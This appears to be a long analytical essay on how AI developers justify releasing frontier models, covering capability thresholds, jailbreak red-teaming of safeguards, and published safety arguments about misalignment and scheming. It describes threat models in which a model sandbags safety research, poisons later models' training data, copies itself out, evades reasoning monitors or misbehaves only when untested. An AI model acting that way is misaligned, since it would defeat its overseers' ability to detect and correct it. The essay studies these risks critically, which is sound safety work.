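An outsider also can't rank the safeguards by strength, because the tests used different measures. Anthropic counted the people who broke its filters and the hours they needed, OpenAI counted the jailbreaks found, and the figure for Argon is a share of sub-tasks. Six jailbreaks in 1,375 hours could reflect a stronger or weaker safeguard than four successful contestants out of 339. To compare the products, testers of equal skill would have to spend the same time attacking each one and score the results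 in the same way.

### Was any designation confirmed or withdrawn?

None of the three developers appears to have published a final answer for any of the four models. Each designation was provisional, but the developers applied the safeguards to later models before anyone settled whether the first model had needed them.

The clearest example is OpenAI's High designation in biology. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI again treated the model as High and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. By February 2026, it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology because it had done so for the other models in the series. OpenAI had dropped the remark about lacking evidence from the biology section, though it had not announced any finding that settled the question. Its models still scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about fixing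 laboratory procedures.

Keeping the High designation in biology was reasonable because newer models were generally more capable and the safeguards already existed. But someone who read only the 2026 card could easily mistake the designation for an established fact, when it had begun as a precaution.

Of the developers, Anthropic said most clearly that it might change its mind. At launch it called the measures for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude 4 You*) and wrote that settling the question of risk would take "more detailed study". It did not specify which study or what result would be enough. Less than three months later, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Opus 4.1, for which it ran tests to rule out ASL-4 and some additional automated tests for ASL-3.

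Both companies have since concluded that newer models crossed these thresholds, Anthropic for weapons and OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity. These decisions suggest that the precautions came at most a few model generations early, but they don't show whether Opus 4 or GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists changes up to early November, dates the latest update to Argon's card to 13 October.

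The developers' documents suggest what evidence could have settled some of these questions. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could have repeated the novice study without the safeguards, to measure the model's ability instead of the product's safety. The study would also have needed more participants, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many, or roughly 140 in each group. Even then, a written quiz can't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

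OpenAI lacked evidence of how GPT-5.3-Codex performed against well-defended targets, which its simulated networks did not include. Tests on hardened software, like those OpenAI later ran on Astra, could have confirmed that the model was High if it had succeeded without help. Failure would have been harder to interpret, since a model can reach High by attacking targets that are only "reasonably hardened".

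## When a threshold has been crossed, how is release justified?

Once a developer concludes that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it can no longer argue that the model is incapable of serious harm, so the case for release depends on the safeguards.

Stein-Perlman described this change in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Safeguards against misuse have to stop people from getting dangerous help through the product and from stealing the model, because a thief could run it without the product's filters.

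Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence about their products, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned filters without explaining what they were. The claims about theft were mostly weaker, and OpenAI, for example, did not specify which attackers it could keep out. These judgements are more than a year old, but newer models still need protection against both misuse and theft. GPT-6 Astra added a third problem, because it is so good at hacking that it could do damage without a malicious user.

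### Why OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI had judged Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be High but not Critical in cybersecurity. Sol could find flaws and build pieces of an attack, but in testing it could not carry out a whole attack on its own.

In expert-led tests, Astra successfully attacked both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and it could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating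 system within 12 hours.

The second browser attack matters because the threshold applies to hardened targets. A strict reader could object that the request to switch builds was a human intervention, which the threshold excludes, but it was a very small one.

Automated tests supported the same conclusion. OpenAI built 22 new challenges around software resembling parts of its own systems, and nearly all of them used previously unknown flaws. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one.

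The outside evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. The successes covered browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which helps show that Astra could break into "many" systems, as the threshold requires. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published these results without explaining how they fit with its own finding. Perhaps Irregular defined "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI did, or gave the model less time.

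More support came after release from *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried both models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through. This is close to the other way of reaching Critical, which is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

Overall, the Critical finding looks well supported. OpenAI also had some reason to avoid the label, since it brought delays and restrictions, although a label like this advertises how capable a model is.

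### What the label required

OpenAI began adding the safeguards for a Critical model before it was sure that Astra was one. On 7 August, the day after concluding that it could not rule Critical out, OpenAI announced that it was isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It was also monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training, and had paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. Staff could use Astra as a coding agent only after a period of restricted deployment.

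It is hard to check whether this satisfied the framework, which required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused only some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. On 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, it restarted a large run.

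OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards by then, which is all the rule requires. But outsiders can't check this because there is no published standard for the Critical level. A watchdog has since complained about missing risk tiers.

Before release, OpenAI wanted protection against malicious users and against Astra itself taking harmful actions without authorisation. For cyber misuse, OpenAI studied three possible catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a breach of the international financial system costing billions of dollars.

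For unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied mainly on training the model to behave well, with monitoring as a second layer. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This doesn't show that the remaining rate is low enough for a model that can do more damage than Sol. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of failures in its tests does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. The monitoring runs while the model works, so OpenAI accepts that harm could occur before the monitoring system intervenes.

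### Keeping the strongest functions from most users

OpenAI limited most of Astra's advanced hacking ability to people it had checked, first the small group of testers and then members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identity, and OpenAI continues to monitor what they do.

Defenders sometimes write a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. It completed 7.4% and 76.9%, respectively, of mock attacks of the kind that organisations commission to test their defences.

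The argument for release is roughly that most users can't reach the abilities described in the Critical finding, because the public version refuses nearly all such work. The figures support this for straightforward requests. They don't measure what a determined attacker could get, or how well the checks keep attackers out of Daybreak Blue. OpenAI lists hijacked accounts of trusted users among the risks it considered.

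OpenAI separately tested the safeguards against determined attackers. Known jailbreaks produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, where Astra otherwise scores 100%. Searches for new jailbreaks found some that obtained help with writing attacks, and OpenAI has added countermeasures that it is still testing. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks, and could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how well the model can still do the work.

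This is more reassuring than the results for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which red teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks. But OpenAI did not report how many hours the four companies spent on Astra, so readers can't tell how hard they looked. For its own automated search, OpenAI gave only a partial figure of about 200,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

OpenAI always intended to widen access. In November it introduced a model trained specially for security work, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and invited defenders to apply for it through Daybreak. If a release is acceptable partly because access is limited, the company needs to justify the release again each time it gives more people access.

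Anthropic had used a blunter restriction in April 2026. It held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Anthropic cited the model's hacking ability, and did not present the restriction as something its Responsible Scaling Policy required. The decision may well have been wise, but outsiders have no rule to check it against. With Astra, they can at least ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework. If Anthropic's framework did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview, nobody can use the framework to work out when the restriction should end.

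### How OpenAI sorted its tests for GPT-6.2

By November OpenAI had made it easier to follow how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Readers of its 2025 system cards often could not tell which tests had mattered, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess each threshold under one heading and "additional informational assessments" under another. The wording is looser for cybersecurity, where the listed tests only "inform" the assessment.

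Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusions for the two new models. The table compares them with those for GPT-6 Astra.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | High | Below High |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public after finding it High in self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this, but did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough in the situations that matter most.

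Sorting the tests also requires deciding which ones belong in the informational group. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experimental results will support. In another, EUREKA-Bench, it has to invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI considers EUREKA-Bench a useful proxy for scientific creativity, which it thinks could enable dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

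A company can reasonably leave a new test out of its release decision while nobody knows how to interpret the scores. But if it sorts its tests after seeing the results, it could label the ones with unfavorable results as informational. It could remove this suspicion by publishing, before testing begins, which tests will count toward the decision and which are only informational.

The biology label also became firmer between the two cards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote in its overview that the model reached High, but in the detailed section it called this a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn. Mowshowitz quotes an unqualified conclusion that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the threshold, but also reports that scores on the tests for High fell slightly. OpenAI may have had other evidence, but a change from "treated as High" to "meets High" needs a stated reason.

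### Reporting risk before and after safeguards

A test score can reflect both a model's dangerous abilities and its training not to use them. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, but it had refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, to get an upper limit on the model's ability, the score rose to 90%.

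The difference is 16 questions, enough to move the model across the threshold. Someone who saw only the 63% might think Astra lacked the knowledge to be dangerous, when the safeguard may have made it refuse questions it could have answered.

In its report on Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological risk was likely to be high before safeguards and acceptable after them. If Meta had published only the final judgement, Muse Spark would have seemed safe even without safeguards.

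Results from before safeguards are added also show roughly what a thief could do with the model, so a company needs them to decide how well to guard it. To decide whether to sell the model, the company needs the results with safeguards in place, which show what a customer can do. Outside testers should therefore say which version they tested. AISI did, warning that it had turned the cyber safeguards off and that its results do not describe Astra as the public uses it.

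Running the same test on the model with and without its safeguards gives the most useful comparison. OpenAI came close to this when it reran ExploitBench with the safeguards on and used jailbreaks to try to get past them. Google's jailbreak figure for Gemini 4 Argon also measures what attackers could still get from the model.

Neither Meta's "acceptable" nor OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a quantity, though, so a reader still can't tell how much risk would have been too much.

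### Is there a pass mark?

OpenAI now publishes cut-offs for some of its capability tests. To judge whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI set cut-offs on four tests of predicting how proteins, viruses and similar systems behave. Three of the cut-offs drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra met none of the cut-offs, and its closest result was 0.53 against a cut-off of 0.60. OpenAI describes the cut-offs as preliminary, but anyone can apply them to the next model.

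OpenAI's public card does not give a refusal rate, number of jailbreaks or share of attacks missed by the safeguards that would have stopped the release. The card only summarizes the internal Safeguards Report that informed the decision, so OpenAI may have a pass mark that it did not publish. Anthropic did not publish an acceptable level of risk for Claude Opus 4 either.

A minimum refusal rate would be a poor pass mark on its own because the rate depends so much on the requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests. In SecureBio's tests, which used a different set of requests, a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of those it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Both results can be right, since SecureBio may have included less dangerous requests. But if the pass mark were 95%, Astra would pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's.

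Comparisons with older models can mislead too. Astra refused far more cyber jailbreaks than Sol did, as a share of prompts, but OpenAI points out that attacker models had created the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Sol was therefore likely to do badly. Astra's figure is more trustworthy, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

The strength of the safeguards also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards together stop 99% of attacks and that attempts are independent. An attacker then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. The same 99% rate could be good enough if the company bans attackers after 10 attempts but inadequate if it takes 100. A reader therefore needs to know both how often the safeguards stop an attack and how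 quickly the company catches attackers.

Better evidence would come from attacks on the whole product by testers about as skilled as the attackers the company fears. The company could set a pass mark that limits how much of the model's dangerous ability these testers may recover in a given number of hours before it cuts off their access. It would need separate tests for protection against theft and for the risk of the model acting without permission. Real attackers might still be better than the testers, so passing would not prove that the product was safe. But if the company wrote down the pass mark before it came under commercial pressure, failing the test would give it a reason to delay the release.

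A company might object that publishing a pass mark could help attackers or encourage the company to do well on the test instead of making the product safer. The second concern is serious, and using new testers to attack each model would reduce it. An attacker would learn very little from the pass mark itself.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found the new GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what they refuse, which made up for only part of the loss. When a release depends on safeguards, weakening them can be as serious as making the model more capable, and readers don't know how much jailbreak resistance OpenAI would have been willing to lose.

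OpenAI says it does have a limit for another safeguard, monitoring a model's written reasoning. Monitoring was less reliable with Astra than with Sol, and OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well. It did not say what the limit was, and eleven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than the earlier Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The new model may have been within the limit, or OpenAI may have found other evidence, but nobody outside the company can tell which.

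## Does publishing the whole safety argument close the gaps?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sometimes published a structured argument as well as test results. They make a series of claims, give evidence for each, and explain how the claims together support a conclusion about risk. Outsiders can then dispute one claim at a time instead of guessing how the company got from its scores to its verdict. Several reviewers have done this and found serious weaknesses even in arguments whose conclusions they accepted.

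Anthropic first tried the method in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for requirements that Anthropic's policy might later impose, and version 3 of the policy did impose them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy's basic design principle is flexibility, so a lot now depends on the Risk Reports.

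### How Anthropic builds its argument

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most formal argument is in the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation deliberately tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

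Anthropic's February report gave its claims short titles such as "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment". The August claims are full sentences, and most include a grade, as in "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This is an improvement because it gives readers a specific statement to disagree with.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means it would appear in a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, which means it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, Anthropic treats the risk as a product:

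risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3), with no separate claim about harm | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
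| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The other three claims support the whole argument. In Claim 1, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get round the checks Anthropic relies on. In Claim 7, it says its list of dangers is good enough, and in Claim 8, that the risk of a person or an AI system deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

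### From one claim to the conclusion

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four sub-claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
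- Anthropic's alignment assessment, its testing of how the models behave, makes it unlikely.

Anthropic combines two grades of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" into an overall "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is badly misaligned, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely to appear with a sound model as with a misaligned one. Four independent kinds would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). But if all four amount to the same observation, that nobody has caught a model behaving this way, the chance falls only to 25%.

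They do share the assumption that the models can't hide misbehaviour. Much of the evidence is that Anthropic looked for misbehaviour and did not find it, which is reassuring only if that assumption holds. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Its evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at reasoning without revealing it, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably true for now, but objected that this evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and do badly on deliberately. Anthropic lists much the same worry among its four limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they may notice tests more often, their abilities and tendencies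 may change suddenly as they grow, and context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find.

To complete the calculation for pervasive misalignment, the reader has to combine Claim 3 with Claim 6 (that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm). Mowshowitz rejected Claim 6 because Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented harm from pervasive misalignment that it failed to detect. Anthropic gave the claim a weak grade and discusses this problem. The low estimate for this kind of misalignment therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3, which in turn depends on Claim 1.

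Claim 5 has a different structure. For most harm from internal use, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, that many of them would probably happen where Anthropic was watching, and that Anthropic would probably notice at least one and then probably stop the harm. All four steps have to be true. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%, and at 80% each it is about 41%. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the conclusion is likely.

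### Where the overall grade comes from

Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support the "very low" rating it had given in February. It chose "low" instead because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that most press coverage led with this change.

Raising the rating was sensible, but the reader gets no rule for how far to raise it. Mowshowitz knew of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" and "medium", and leaned toward "medium". A reader could accept every claim Anthropic makes and still not know what the overall rating should be.

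Mowshowitz also noticed an inconsistency. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The overall risk includes this risk and can't be smaller than it, so the overall rating could never have been "very low". Anthropic might reply that it used "low" more loosely in Claim 8 than in the final rating, but then readers need to know that the word has two meanings. The mistake, if it is one, did not affect the published rating, but nobody could have found it if Anthropic had published only the rating.

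Claim 7 matters as much as any of the grades, because the calculation covers only the eight listed dangers. Mowshowitz considered the list useful but not sufficient. Anthropic had prepared specifically for those eight, so its confidence about them is weak evidence of its readiness for a danger it had not thought of. The section also excludes a model's honest mistakes and sloppy work, which can also do serious damage.

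Readers can also dispute the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic expects testing to reveal misalignment that occurs in a broad range of situations. But a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz pointed out that such misalignment would count as context-dependent, although it could affect almost everything the model did after release.

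Mowshowitz became modestly less confident that the risk was low after reading the full argument, because he had expected Anthropic's best arguments to be stronger. In the same review, he praised the company for disclosing so much. A company that publishes its reasoning gives critics more to attack, so a competitor that publishes only a rating may attract less criticism even if its reasoning is worse.

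### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it removed text that might help people misuse the model or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. An internal team that stress-tests the argument could read the full version.

Commercial sensitivity is the harder reason to assess because the company decides how much the public would benefit from information the public hasn't seen. Redactions also affect some claims more than others. Readers can check the logic connecting Claims 3 and 6 without any secret information, but they need the examples to judge claims about how well a control works.

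The reports have still revealed important facts. According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure in August was that 133 million contractor chats took place between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had relied heavily on those filters. Readers can therefore learn from a complete safety argument, long after a release, that a safeguard covered less than they had assumed.

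### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

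The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

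Their doubt about the methods is the most damaging of these criticisms. If Anthropic would probably have reached the same rating whether the risk was low or somewhat higher, a reader can learn little from it, as with a score on a saturated test.

METR relied on what Anthropic had written for its October review, so it could find gaps in the argument but could not check the underlying records. For the pilot report a year earlier, METR had received drafts with and without redactions and other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The October review came more than three months after the date the Risk Report covered, and by then Anthropic had released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

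### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the reasons

A reviewer's reason for agreeing that the risk is low often doesn't matter for a single decision about an existing model, but it does matter for the next model. Capabilities are growing fast, so a reason that depends on their limits is temporary.

In this invented example, two people each estimate the risk from a model at 0.1% by multiplying the chance that it is badly misaligned, the chance that it is capable of catastrophic harm, and the chance that nobody stops it. They then repeat the calculation for a much more capable model, changing only the chance that it is capable of catastrophic harm.

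| | Misaligned | Capable of the harm | Not stopped | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the training, current model | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Trusts the limits on capability, current model | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Trusts the training, next model | 1% | 80% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Trusts the limits on capability, next model | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |

The two people in the example agree about the current model, but their estimates for its successor differ by a factor of ten. METR's position is closer to that of the person who trusts the limits on capability. Anthropic also relies on such limits, since Claim 1 is about something the models can't do, so it and METR disagree less sharply than the people in the example. But if METR is right, Anthropic can't reuse most of its August argument for a much stronger model.

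METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

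METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Nobody had that later evidence on the day of release. METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds when it decided to release the model. A weakly supported decision can turn out well, so someone reconstructing the decision needs to assess the grounds for release separately from whether the model was safe.

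A reviewer can also accept the overall conclusion while doubting a step that has consequences of its own. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But Anthropic thought the models had not crossed its early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research, and METR found it plausible that they had.

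Anthropic plans to have several protections ready by the time its models reach that threshold, including ambitious security research and complete logs of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for problems. In the summer, Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to completing the full list. If the models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic was behind on its own plan, even though it and METR agreed that the immediate risk was low.

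### Can outsiders check the reviewer?

METR had much better access for its November work than for its October review. Anthropic gave it a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

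METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is better than silent redaction. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers cannot tell whether another expert would interpret the same evidence differently.

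Greater access made METR's judgement better informed, but readers had to trust METR on the points where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. This is still a gain, since METR doesn't earn money from the models. Two reviewers with full access, working separately, would be better because readers could at least see whether they agreed.

### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

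Google DeepMind took a narrower approach in 2025. It published a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company therefore did not have to show that the model's goals were good. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
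- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published an assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, after each spending about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its main claim and could comment on a draft. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model.

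They objected mainly to the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both disasters happened without stealth, when someone with the right access made one bad change and the normal checks failed.

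Google DeepMind could answer that the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate harm. A scheming model would need some stealth to get a harmful change past a reviewer, but it might need only enough to make the change look like an ordinary mistake, which is much less than the stealth of a top human. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a financial measure of severe harm.

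If a model can cause severe harm without being as stealthy as top humans, evidence that Gemini lacked that level of stealth no longer supports the conclusion, and Google DeepMind would have to rely on the model's limited situational awareness. The reviewers found the support for that argument weak as well. The sources Google DeepMind cited showed that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but did not establish the minimum a model would need to cause severe harm.

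The company also claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

Other gaps made the claim hard to test. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own measure. It was unclear whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by a company with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted to know what behaviour would make the case invalid, especially since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks.

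Two of the reviewers tried a formal method for weighing how strongly the test results supported each claim. The exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but its results were not directly useful. A more formal structure makes the judgements in an argument easier to find, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

### Which decision does the argument support?

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5, or had written it only as exploratory research. They had looked for an answer in the company's safety framework and the model card. This gap is different from a weak premise. Even if the argument had been perfect, it might not have been the company's reason for releasing the model. (Google has since said that it relied on safety cases for Gemini 4 Argon.)

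Anthropic's Risk Reports are also hard to connect to particular decisions. Before staff could use Model 2 widely, the company held a review and tried the model in more tightly controlled settings. Mowshowitz reports that this review was much shorter than the later assessment, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. The long argument Anthropic published in August may explain why the company was comfortable with Model 2 by then, but it can't be the full basis for the earlier decision to let staff use the model widely.

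OpenAI's new process could help with this problem. In November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If OpenAI dates each case and keeps it with the review it supported, it will have a record of what it believed when it made the decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published any of these cases. If it keeps them internal, outsiders will know that an argument exists but won't be able to check it, as happened with the Safeguards Report for GPT-6 Astra.

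OpenAI could tell readers a good deal without publishing everything if it listed its claims, how confident it was in each, and which release they supported. Anthropic lists its claims and most of their grades in the contents pages of its Risk Report, apparently without revealing anything that would help an attacker or a competitor.

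## Who makes the final judgement, and how much of it is published?

A few senior people in the company have to decide whether to accept the argument for a release, however detailed it is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon organise this step differently, and outsiders learn much more about the evidence than about the discussion.

### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI separates advice from decisions most clearly. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, or decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

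OpenAI did not name these advisers in its April 2025 framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, which prepared the evidence, and given its work to senior staff in several other teams, according to Goryachev (2026), citing a Financial Times report from August.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, they decided which safety level applied after receiving a capabilities report from the specialist teams that tested the model, and criticism of that report from a separate Alignment Stress Testing team. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, they also had to report any decision to release the model to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They had to include the internal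 feedback, so the board and the trust could read objections that were not public.

Google requires a governance body to approve its safety cases. It named three internal councils in version 2 of its framework, but in version 3 it referred only to the "appropriate governance function".

Amazon's testers report any result above a critical threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president whose team developed the model. Senior leaders then review the case and make a go/no-go decision.

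### Can anyone inside the company push back?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores.

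| What the framework sets out | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company makes go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | At least 50% | 75% |
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
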